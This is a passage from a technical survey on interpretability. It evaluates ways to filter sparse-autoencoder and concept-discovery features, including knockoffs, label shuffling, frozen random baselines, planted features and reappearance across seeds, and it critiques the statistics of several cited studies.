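Enkhbayar sets $s$ to twice the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, capped at 0.95. This eigenvalue is the variance in the direction in which the features vary least, so redundant features make it small. For example, two features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 have a smallest eigenvalue of 0.1, so $s = 0.2$ and each decoy has a correlation of 0.8 with its original. Because all features share one $s$, a single redundant pair makes every decoy resemble its original more closely. A feature that hardly varies has the same effect, since the published algorithm centres the features without rescaling them. Close resemblance makes relevant features harder to detect, but it doesn't cause false picks.

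The next step is to fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from all features and all knockoffs together, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. If $\beta_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$ and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ that of its knockoff, the statistic is

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

A relevant feature should have a larger coefficient than its decoy, so its $W$ should be positive. An irrelevant feature is indistinguishable from its decoy, so its $W$ is as likely to be negative as positive.

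### The threshold

This symmetry allows us to estimate the number of false picks without knowing which ones they are. If three features have a $W$ of -0.5 or less, then about three irrelevant features probably have a $W$ of 0.5 or more. For any value $t$, let $n_+$ be the number of features with a $W$ of at least $t$, and $n_-$ the number with a $W$ of $-t$ or less. The knockoff+ threshold is the smallest $t$, among the sizes of the $W_j$, for which $n_+$ is at least 1 and

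$$\frac{1 + n_-}{n_+} \le q$$

where $q$ is the target false discovery rate. The filter keeps every feature with a $W$ at or above the threshold.

In this example, 14 features have $W$ values of 1.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.45, 0.4, 0.35, 0.3, -0.25, 0.2, -0.1 and 0.05. The target is $q = 0.1$.

| $t$ | Features with $W \ge t$ | Features with $W \le -t$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 9 | 0 | 1/9 = 0.11 |
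| 0.3 | 10 | 0 | 1/10 = 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 1 | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 1 | 2/11 = 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 2 | 3/11 = 0.27 |
| 0.05 | 12 | 2 | 3/12 = 0.25 |

Only $t = 0.3$ meets the target, so the filter keeps ten features. If the tenth value were -0.3 instead of 0.3, no threshold would meet it and the filter would keep no features, although nine are clearly ahead of their decoys.

Because of the 1 in the numerator, the ratio is at least 1 divided by the number of picks, even if no feature has a negative $W$. A 10% target therefore needs at least ten picks, and a 20% target needs at least five. This isn't a problem for an SAE, but ACE and ICE typically return only 10 to 25 concepts per class. If only eight of those are relevant, a knockoff filter with a 10% target will usually return an empty list.

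### Are the other 75% noise?

Enkhbayar tested SAE features of Pythia-70M, a small language model, on 4,096 sentences from film reviews that people had labelled as positive or negative. The SAE had 32,768 features, and the test covered the 512 with the highest average activation. With a 10% target, the threshold was 0.158 and the filter kept 129 features. The formula implies that at most 11 features had a $W$ of -0.158 or less, since (11 + 1)/129 is 0.093 and (12 + 1)/129 is 0.101, which exceeds the target.

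Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of these features encode information relevant to the task and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The second claim doesn't follow, because sentiment is the only label and a feature that perfectly detected legal language would count as irrelevant. Different labels would give a different list of relevant features, and the method can't be used without labels.

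Even for sentiment, the filter's failure to pick a feature isn't evidence that the feature is irrelevant. Of the 512 features, 332 had a positive $W$, so at most 180 had a negative one. If irrelevant features are split evenly between positive and negative $W$, at most about 180 of the positive ones are irrelevant. That leaves roughly 150 relevant features, or 30% of the total, and more if some relevant features had a negative $W$. The filter picked 129 features, of which about 117 are probably relevant, so it must have missed dozens of relevant ones.

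Knockoffs test whether a concept is still linked to the label once the other concepts are known, which is narrower than testing for any link. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) makes the same distinction when testing how important concepts are for a model's predictions. One null hypothesis is that the concept is independent of the prediction, and the other is that it is independent given the other concepts. If two features respond to the same praise words, each is superfluous given the other, so a correct knockoff test may drop both. The deletion tests in the previous section fail on redundant concepts for the same reason.

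Enkhbayar's study uses labels from people rather than Pythia's predictions. A feature that passes therefore contains information about sentiment that the model may not use. Enkhbayar acknowledges this and suggests combining knockoffs with interventions.

The guarantee depends on the decoys being hard to distinguish from the real features. The decoys are drawn from a normal distribution, although the introduction says the method doesn't assume one. SAE features are often exactly zero and, with ReLU, never negative. One of the features with the highest $W$ was active on only 5% of the inputs. A normally distributed decoy for it would almost never be zero and would often be negative, so the two would be easy to tell apart. Because the decoys match the features' averages and covariances but not their full distribution, the 10% is approximate. It is also an average over repetitions of the procedure,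 so it doesn't guarantee that at most 10% of these 129 features are wrong.

Some of the supporting figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The average $W$ of the kept features is 5.4 times the average absolute $W$ of the rejected ones, which Enkhbayar compares with a usual standard of two to three. But a filter that keeps the largest values will always produce a gap. If all 512 values were normally distributed noise around zero, keeping the top quarter would give a ratio of 2. Enkhbayar also describes the features with the most negative $W$ as actively misleading, but irrelevant features produce such values by chance, and the method relies on this. The experiment used a single random seed, and other knockoffs might have led to a different selection.

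### Shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels avoids the assumption about distributions. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a system for finding biological patterns in nucleotide sequences, ranks the examples by each feature's value, adds up the ranks of the positive examples, and compares the sum with those from 100,000 random shuffles of the labels. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as extreme, with a correction that keeps it above zero. The test works equally well for features that are mostly zero.

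The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then controls the false discovery rate at a target $q$. It sorts the $p$ p-values and keeps the $k$ smallest, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $kq/p$. With 512 features and a 10% target, a single relevant feature can pass, because the limit for one feature is 0.0002 and 100,000 shuffles can produce p-values as low as 0.00001. With all 32,768 features, the limit for one feature falls to 0.000003, so at least four would have to pass together unless there are more shuffles.

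Benjamini–Hochberg is valid if the features are independent or positively dependent. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli allows any dependence, but divides the limits by $\sum_{i=1}^{p} 1/i$, which is 6.8 for 512 features. Shuffling tests each feature separately, so both features for praise words would pass, as would a road feature that predicts "police van" only because roads and wheels appear together. Shuffling is therefore better for building a first list, while knockoffs are better for finding which features add predictive information that the others lack.

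### SAEs with frozen random parts

Knockoffs test individual features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the scores by which researchers judge whole SAEs. They trained SAEs in which one part kept its random starting values:

- In the Frozen Decoder, the features' directions stay random, and training adjusts only when each feature is active.
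- In the Frozen Encoder, the vectors that detect each feature stay random, and training adjusts the activation thresholds and the directions.
- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, the directions may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

If the usual scores measure how well an SAE has learned the model's features, a normally trained SAE should score much higher than these three baselines. Korznikov and colleagues report that the baselines match it, scoring 0.87 against its 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. Interpretability is the auto-interpretation score. Probing measures how accurately the single best feature identifies a property of a text, such as its sentiment or language. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering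 others, such as the language people speak there.

These headline figures combine the best results of different baselines. The next table shows each baseline's results separately for the BatchTopK type, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with an average of 160 active features.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
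| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The Frozen Decoder, which scored 0.69 for probing, did poorly at editing, while the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which scored 0.73 for editing, did worse at probing, particularly with five features. None of the baselines matched the normal SAE throughout. Korznikov and colleagues also ran 30 comparisons per measure across layers, models and types of SAE, with three training runs each. The normal SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. With only three runs, the remaining cases don't show that the baselines equal the normal SAE.

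The editing score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves the others alone, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma, every BatchTopK SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51, trained or not. On Llama 3 8B, one baseline had an explained variance of 0 and performed at chance in probing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the normally trained SAE. The scores are similar in both cases because editing barely worked for either the trained SAEs or the baselines. On layer 12 the scores are well above 0.5, so the comparison is informative.

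Korznikov and colleagues themselves point out a weakness of probing. The test picks whichever of the dictionary's 73,728 features best separates positive from negative examples, and with so many to choose from, some random feature will separate them fairly well. This is the multiple testing problem again, and it also affects a filter that keeps whichever features correlate best with a label.

### How random is a nearly frozen direction?

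The Soft-Frozen Decoder does best overall, so it matters a lot whether its directions are really random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability below $10^{-315}$ that any of the 73,728 starting directions lies within the permitted distance of a given model feature. They conclude that the SAE must be using near-random directions efficiently.

But a direction can carry a lot of information about a feature without being closely aligned with it. If a trained direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction, the angle between them is 37 degrees, and the trained direction can have a component of length 0.6 at right angles to the start. Training can align this component with a feature of the model and reach a similarity of 0.6 with that feature. By comparison, two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions, like Gemma's, typically have a similarity of about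 0.02.

The tests with tighter limits support this reading. When the directions had to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to their starting points, the editing score was still 0.681. When they began from the same kind of starting point but couldn't move at all, it was 0.562. Letting the directions move by at most 18 degrees therefore closed three quarters of the gap to the normal SAE.

Normal training may not move the directions much further. In *Feature Lottery?* (2026), the directions of an SAE trained on Pythia-160M ended with an average similarity of 0.895 to their random starting values, so a lower limit of 0.8 would hardly have constrained this SAE. In the same study, directions were a poor guide to what a feature responds to. Between consecutive checkpoints, the directions always had a similarity of at least 0.98, while the similarity of the features' activation patterns was sometimes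 as low as 0.13. The encoder can therefore still learn when a feature should be active, even if the feature's direction is frozen.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is therefore too close to an ordinary SAE to serve as a placebo. The completely frozen versions are better placebos, and they do clearly worse on some measures. The Frozen Encoder is the most informative for auto-interpretation because its detecting vectors are fully random. About 30% of its features still scored above 0.7.

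Some random features look meaningful to people as well as to language models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports an experiment in which annotators looked for patterns in the sentences that activated a direction most strongly. They found one for 82% of 33 random directions and 80% of 25 individual coordinates of the model, but for only 14% of 29 sets of random sentences. The sentences that most strongly activate any given direction have similar activations, and a trained network gives similar activations to similar sentences. The coherence filters described earlier would keep many of these random directions. Coherent examples show that the network has organised its activations, but not that it uses the particular direction being tested.

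### Networks that never learned anything

Heap and colleagues randomized the model instead of the SAE. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared each trained model with several random versions. One was the model before training. In the others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. Some of these versions also replaced the embeddings, the vectors that represent input words or word pieces, while others kept the trained ones.

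They also included a control in which auto-interpretation should fail. It used the trained model but gave every occurrence of a word a new random embedding, so "snake" had a different vector each time. Scores were near chance. The scoring method can therefore detect features with no consistent link to the text, but it has much more trouble with features that track the text through an untrained network.

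A simple explanation is that many features in random networks respond to a single word. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, and the description "active on the word *span*" is easy to write and easy to test. Heap and colleagues checked this with the entropy of each feature's activations. If $p_v$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on word $v$, the entropy is

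$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

It is 0 for a feature that responds to one word and 2.3 for one that responds equally to ten.

| Model | Auto-interpretation score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | High | Rises in later layers |
| Random weights | Often similarly high | Low in all layers |
| New random embedding for every word | Near chance | High in all layers |

Neither the score nor the entropy is enough by itself. A filter that required both to be high would remove most features of random networks and of the control. It would also remove trained-model features that correctly respond to a single word, so it is useful only for finding abstract concepts.

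Interpretability researchers mostly accepted the result but not its most pessimistic interpretation. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter points out that all three features in the paper's sample for a random model responded to single words. Others blame the evaluation method and expect well-trained SAE features from real models to be much better. They also quote a 2023 Anthropic experiment in which SAE features from a one-layer model with random weights either responded to single words or had no interpretation that made much sense. Heap and colleagues likewise found a much clearer difference in small models than in large ones, and they explicitly don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

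These replies support the use of SAEs, but they don't justify filtering concepts by the score. If single-word features score best because they are easy to describe, such a filter will favor them in trained models too. The bias that produces high scores in random networks would then cause the filter to remove abstract concepts.

### Turning random baselines into a filter

A random baseline can provide a threshold for a score that lacks one. Suppose 300 of 1,000 features from a normal SAE score above 0.95, as do 240 of 1,000 features from a Frozen Encoder. If noisy features in the normal SAE score like the frozen features, up to 240 of the 300, or 80%, could be noise. The reasoning is the same as for knockoffs, with the frozen features as decoys. If 150 normal features but only 15 frozen ones scored above 0.99, the estimate at that threshold would be 10%. Averages such as 0.87 and 0.90 don't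 show whether such a threshold exists. The estimate would err on the high side, because some frozen features respond to something real.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen versions alongside any new type of SAE, on the same data and preferably several times, and comparing them on each measure separately. In their experiments, one SAE took about 12 hours to train on a single high-end processor, so the frozen versions add about 36 hours per repetition. That is practical for someone publishing a dictionary, but less so for someone who only wants to clean up an existing one.

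Mismatched descriptions are a control that takes less work to run. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses SAE features to check a language model's predictions about clinical trials, has passages written to fit a feature's name and tests whether the feature is active on them. Random directions can pass this test because they are active on almost any text. On passages written for a different feature's name, neurons and random directions still reached 36–66% accuracy, while SAE features fell to 2–4%. A filter could subtract each feature's mismatched score from its matched score. Predicting a trial's sample size also took fewer SAE features (107) than random directions (408) in a sparse linear model.

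Even stable scores need such controls. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines how much scores on a common set of SAE tests vary between repeated runs, how well they agree with known features, and whether they distinguish stages of training. A score could be stable and distinguish stages of training, yet still be almost as high for random features. Only the comparison with known features shows whether a high score means the SAE has found them.

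### Recovering 3,200 planted directions

To make that comparison, Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in a space with 100 dimensions:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i c_i f_i$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. On average, 20 features are active at a time. They trained four types of SAE with 3,200 features each and set each SAE to use 20 at a time. These are the correct numbers, which nobody would know for a real model. For each planted direction, they looked for the learned direction with the highest cosine similarity.

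In the first version of the data, all features were equally frequent. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, even though these three explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, for instance, only three of the 3,200 features had a match with a similarity above 0.8. TopK keeps exactly 20 features for every input, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's stricter rule leaves less room for alternative solutions.

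In the second version, the frequencies varied from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000, which is closer to real data. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Explained variance can be high when recovery is low because the most frequent 8% of the features account for 55% of all activity, while half of the features are active in fewer than one input in 2,200. Missing the entire rarer half would barely increase an SAE's training loss.

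This limits what any filter can do. If an SAE of the three weaker types returns 3,200 candidates, they contain only about 250 of the planted concepts. A perfect filter could remove everything else, but it couldn't recover the other 2,950 planted concepts, most of which are rare. A filter that prefers frequent features would look excellent on this data, because the frequent features are also the correct ones, but it would fail on a dictionary whose rare features were real.

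Earlier tests with planted features were more encouraging. In an artificial test, Heap and colleagues found that SAEs could recover the planted features almost perfectly if the sparsity penalty was in the right range and the dictionary was large enough. According to Korznikov and colleagues, earlier studies typically planted only about twice as many features as dimensions, compared with 32 times as many in theirs. Other methods can also struggle to recover planted features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compared SAEs with a classical dictionary-learning method that computes each code through repeated corrections instead of a single pass through an encoder. With 100 planted features, the classical method found directions close to the true ones, while the SAEs levelled off further away. With 5,000 planted features, neither method found directions close to the true ones.

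Korznikov and colleagues had planted features that were independent of each other, unlike features in real models, so they repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features. TopK was again the best. TopK with 20 active features and BatchTopK with 100 explained almost the same share of the variance (0.897 and 0.891), but the average similarity between a planted feature and its closest match was 0.64 for TopK and 0.49 for BatchTopK.

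On real activations from Gemma, frozen versions of TopK scored almost as well as the normal one. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's success on planted features is an artefact of the simple data. This inference conflicts with their main argument, because if we can't tell from scores on real activations whether an SAE has learned the right features, we can't use those scores to conclude that TopK has failed to learn them.

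### Random words among bird attributes

Planting can also test a filter directly. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) study concept bottleneck models that use written concepts, such as "has a yellow belly". To judge a list of concepts before training, they use a network trained on images and text to measure how well each concept fits an image. They convert the results for the 100 best-fitting concepts into shares that add up to 1 and compute the entropy of these shares. Low entropy means a few concepts stand out, which they take as a sign of a relevant list. Entropy is highest, at 4.61, when all 100 shares are equal.

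Tapli and colleagues tested a filter that repeatedly removes the concept whose removal lowers the entropy most. They ran it on a list in which 75% of the entries were bird attributes and 25% were random strings of letters. They report that 17.9% of the concepts it removed were random strings, compared with 13.7% when they removed concepts at random.

These figures don't fit the description. If a quarter of the list is random strings, about a quarter of the concepts removed at random should be random strings, and an average over ten trials shouldn't be as low as 13.7%. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The accompanying graph counts the random strings each method removed, so the percentages may be shares of the planted strings. If so, the filter caught 17.9% of them, and random removal caught 13.7%, which is the average expected from removing 13.7% of the list at random.

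On this reading, about a third of the filter's removals were random strings, because 25% × 17.9/13.7 is 33%. That is better than the 25% expected by chance, but the other two thirds were bird attributes. The bird list has 370 attributes, so the mixture would contain about 123 random strings. The filter would have removed 22 of them, while random removal would remove 17 on average. Random removal would reach 22 or more roughly one time in ten, so the filter's result may be partly luck.

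Random strings are easy to recognise as noise, but the entropy measure sometimes fails on harder decoys. Tapli and colleagues also tried a list of terms from an article on Roman law, and computed the entropy with four networks on three image collections. The relevant list had a lower entropy than the random strings in all 12 combinations, but the Roman law terms had a lower entropy than the relevant list in four of them. For bird photos and the network CLIP, the values were 4.42 for Roman law and 4.46 for the birds' real attributes. These results contradict the paper's description of the relevant lists as consistently the best. Real noisy concepts are seldom gibberish, so a planted test should include meaningful words unrelated to the images.

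The same study shows that accuracy can't replace such a test. Many concept bottleneck models compute the concepts from the image's activation $f(x)$ by one matrix, $W_c$, and the class scores from the concepts by another, $W_f$. The result is

$$W_f W_c f(x) = W f(x)$$

which is an ordinary linear classifier. With enough concepts, it can reach the same accuracy whatever their names are. On a set of photos from 100 classes, such models were more than 85% accurate with either random strings or Roman law terms as concepts. When Tapli and colleagues put a nonlinear step into the part that computes the concepts, random strings lowered the accuracy by about 25 points. That still leaves it at around 60%, where guessing would give 1%, so even this version gets a lot of information through meaningless concepts. Completeness scores that measure accuracy need the same control, with random vectors in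 place of the discovered ones.

### Placebos for interventions and for the filter itself

Removing random concepts can serve as a control in deletion tests. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) removed the ten most influential concepts from each of 5,000 images, which changed CLIP's prediction for 16.9% of them. Removing ten random concepts changed it for 1.4%, so the effect depends on which concepts are removed. But removing a random concept hardly changes the activation if that concept is almost absent from the image. A stricter comparison would remove random directions, scaled to change the activation as much as removing the influential concepts does. The study's conclusion that the concepts don't reflect spurious correlations is also too strong. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, removing "water" will change its predictions even though the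 correlation is spurious.

A filter with several steps needs a control for each step, because otherwise one step may get credit for an improvement that another produced. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) looks for shortcuts in image classifiers by listing candidate explanations in words and testing them with edits to the images. Filtering raised the list's precision by 0.18 on average over nine runs. But in the first round, the statistical test rejected none of the 89 candidates it examined, and comparing the edits with a placebo changed nothing. The whole improvement came from an earlier step that set aside candidates such as sailboats and seagulls, because no exact edit existed for them. The test rejected candidates only in later rounds.

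## Filtering by reappearance across repeated runs

Most discovery methods start from random choices, such as the starting centres in k-means, the starting tables in NMF and the starting weights in an SAE. A number called the random seed determines these choices, so rerunning a method with a new seed shows which of its concepts depend on them.

A concept that disappears when the method is rerun with a new random seed is suspect, because the network and the data haven't changed. If one run returns "wheel" and "wet asphalt" and the next returns only "wheel", then "wet asphalt" appeared in the first run at least partly by chance. It may still be real, since the second run may have missed it or represented the same part of the activation space differently.

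Repeated runs also make cherry-picking easy. In *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation*, Tran, Akimoto and colleagues (2021) explain a letter classifier through concepts such as the middle stroke of an E. Each training run gave a different set of concepts, and they warn that users might keep retraining until they get the concepts they want. If one run in ten gives a pleasing set by chance, ten runs have a 65% chance of producing at least one. To exclude failed training, Tran and colleagues measured agreement between only the best four of ten runs, so a user who trains once should probably expect less agreement than they report. Fixing the number of runs in advance and reporting all of them prevents cherry-picking.

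### Matching concepts between runs

The order of the concepts in a run is arbitrary, so the first step is to match the concepts in one run to those in another. The usual measure is the cosine similarity of their vectors, and the usual threshold for a match is 0.7, an angle of 46 degrees. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, so a match at this threshold is very unlikely to arise by chance. Among 16,384 random directions in such a space, even the one closest to a given vector would typically have a similarity of only about 0.14.

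Nearest matching takes the most similar concept in the second run, even if another concept has already been matched to it. One-to-one matching gives every concept a different partner and chooses the pairs that make the total similarity as high as possible. A standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds them. Suppose two runs return two concepts each, with these similarities:

| | Wheel in run 2 | Road in run 2 |
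|---|---|---|
| Wheel in run 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Tyre in run 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

With nearest matching, the wheel and the tyre both match the wheel in run 2, so both count as found again. One-to-one matching pairs wheel with wheel and tyre with road, because the total similarity of those pairs (0.9 + 0.3) is higher than that of the alternative (0.1 + 0.8). The tyre's match then has a similarity of only 0.3, so the tyre does not count as found again. For large SAEs, the choice of method seems to matter little. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried both, the two sets of matched features overlapped by 98%.

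The choice of which vectors must match matters more. Paulo and Belrose require both a feature's direction and the vector that detects it to reach a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the same counterpart. Under this rule, two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Across nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the others. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only the directions. In dictionaries of the same size for a version of the same model, they found that 8–11% of the features almost never reappeared. The layers and the training data also differed, but the looser rule probably explains part of the gap.

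Agreement between runs is evidence only if their random choices differ. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect the shared seed helped an earlier study match features between neighbouring layers.

### Counting reappearances

The reappearance rate is the share of reruns that contain a match. If $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in the first run and $d_j^{(k)}$ is the direction of feature $j$ in rerun $k$, the estimate from $N$ reruns is

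$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. With 95 reruns, a stable feature needs at least 91 matches and an unstable one has at most four.

A few reruns can't measure the rate this precisely. A feature with a true rate of 0.75 has a probability of $0.75^5 = 0.24$ of matching in all of five reruns, so it will often look perfectly reproducible. With 95 reruns, the same feature would have less than a one in ten million chance of matching in at least 91. A filter that requires a match in every rerun needs 11 reruns to keep the chance of passing this feature below 5%. But it would also reject a feature with a true rate of 0.98 about 20% of the time,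 so it is better to allow a few misses.

When a method has several stages, each can add variation. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) studies a model that predicts patients' deaths. Features matched across three complete runs had an average similarity of 0.72. To separate the stages, the paper then retrains only the dictionary, followed by only the part that selects concepts for a prediction, and compares both with random baselines. Separating the stages shows whether an unstable explanation comes from the concepts or from the choice among them.

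### Ninety-six SAEs for GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order, so the SAEs differed only in their starting weights. Each had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. The average reappearance rate was about 0.75, but few features were near that. About 52% were stable and 10% were unstable. (Another table in the paper gives 45% and 8% for what appears to be the same setup.) Longer training reduced the unstable share only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

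Because most features have match rates near 0 or 1, a filter needs far fewer than 95 reruns. A feature with a rate of 0.98 matches in all of five reruns 90% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.02 matches in none of them equally often. Any features that five reruns misplace will mostly be those with rates in the middle.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable features matter by removing random groups of features from the SAE's reconstruction and feeding the result back into GPT-2. Unstable features are active at 0.18% of positions on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. The unstable groups therefore accounted for about 1.6 times as many activations. Removing them still barely changed the explained variance and only slightly worsened GPT-2's next-word predictions, while removing the smaller stable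 groups did much more damage.

This supports dropping unstable features when the aim is to explain GPT-2's typical behaviour. It doesn't show that each unstable feature is unimportant, because the damage is averaged over all positions, and a feature that decides the prediction in only a few texts would hardly change the average. Unstable features also tend to be rare, so this filter shares the bias against rare concepts.

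Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. Typical descriptions of unstable features are "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words" and "words starting with 'El' or 'el'", whereas some stable features respond to reflexive pronouns or phrases that express purpose. Among features with reasonably accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appears in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. GPT-5 could distinguish stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy using only their descriptions.

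Filtering by description would be a poor substitute for reruns because stable features far outnumber unstable ones. In this sample, a rule against substrings would remove about 740 stable features (11.3% of 6,547) and about 397 unstable ones (38.9% of 1,020). GPT-5's test used equal numbers from each group. If GPT-5 were equally accurate on both groups in the full dictionary, only about 58% of the features it labelled unstable would be unstable, even excluding features that fall between the two groups.

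Descriptions can also sound convincing when the network has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and, like Heap and colleagues before them, found that features could still have high auto-interpretation scores. But the share of features that reappeared across runs fell sharply, so checking for reappearance revealed a problem that the descriptions did not.

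But a filter on reappearance could also drop clearly described features of trained models, such as the one for legal language in Paulo and Belrose's study.

### Different descriptions of the same subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features are different descriptions of structure that does reappear across runs. Suppose some of a model's activations fill a plane. One run might learn three features pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees in that plane, and another run might learn three pointing at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can produce any point in the plane by adding positive amounts of two neighbouring features. The closest features from different runs are 60 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none match. All six therefore count as unstable, even though both runs found the same plane.

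A subspace is such a plane or its equivalent in more dimensions. To test whether the subspaces reappear, Gerasimov and colleagues took the unstable directions of run $a$ and found the $r$ main directions among them. They then calculated how much of another run's unstable directions lies in the subspace these span:

$$\frac{\lVert P^{(a)} X^{(s)} \rVert^2}{\lVert X^{(s)} \rVert^2}$$

Here the columns of $X^{(s)}$ are the unstable directions of run $s$, and $P^{(a)}$ projects them onto the subspace from run $a$. In the arrow example, the share is 1 for $r = 2$. For GPT-2, subspaces from other runs captured nearly as much of a run's unstable directions as its own subspace did.

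This result is less striking than the example because the unstable features of GPT-2 spread over the equivalent of roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions. A random 500-dimensional subspace would capture about 65% of any set of features by chance. Stronger evidence comes from a linear classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions. Its F1 score was around 0.7, and almost as high on SAEs from other runs, compared with about 0.2 for labelling every feature as unstable. Unstable features therefore lie in a region of the activation space that is similar across runs.

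In an artificial test, Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 features in a space with 32 dimensions and placed 20 of them in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. The 20 in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, so real features can fail the filter because they are crowded together.

The crowding doesn't fully explain that rate, though. At a threshold of 0.7, each direction in a plane matches a quarter of all the directions in that plane. If each run had placed 20 random directions there, nearly every one would have had a match by chance. Most of the learned directions probably lay partly outside the plane, so the SAEs recovered it only approximately. Gerasimov and colleagues say the test demonstrates a possible mechanism but doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

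A filter that deletes unstable features one by one can therefore remove a region that appears in every run. It could instead keep the region as one concept with several directions, as MCD does, and delete only unstable features that lie outside any reproducible subspace. The reader would then learn that the model represents something there, without being given a list of arbitrary parts.

### A dictionary of features from many runs

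Repeated runs can also supply features to replace the ones a filter removes. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs and skipped any with a similarity of 0.7 or more to one already in the pool. They then built a new SAE from the 16,384 features with the highest reappearance rates and trained it briefly. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. An SAE built from the features with the lowest rates did worse than one trained equally briefly from random weights.

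The new SAE's average auto-interpretation score was 0.850, compared with 0.818 for an ordinary SAE. It was also slightly better at identifying properties of a text from a single feature (0.673 against 0.656), but slightly worse on two tests that remove information by switching features off. During the brief training, some features drifted towards directions that reappear less often, so directions with low reappearance rates must be of some use for rebuilding the activations.

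Pooling requires several full training runs, and a different type of SAE may produce reproducible features with less compute. The table compares four types on the same layer of GPT-2. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with different numbers of active features.

| SAE type | Active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
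| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this table, the more variance a type explains, the fewer stable features it has. Several groups have tried to avoid this trade-off by changing how SAEs learn.

### Archetypal SAEs

An ordinary SAE may place its directions anywhere in the activation space, including regions that no input reaches. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) restricts each direction to the convex hull of the data, meaning it must be a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. From the wheel (4, 1, 0) and the grass (0, 1, 5), the SAE could form (2, 1, 2.5), the average of the two, but not (5, -1, 0).

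Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical, so they first summarise the data with K-means as 32,000 centres. If the rows of $C$ are these centres and the rows of $W$ are the weights, the dictionary is

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

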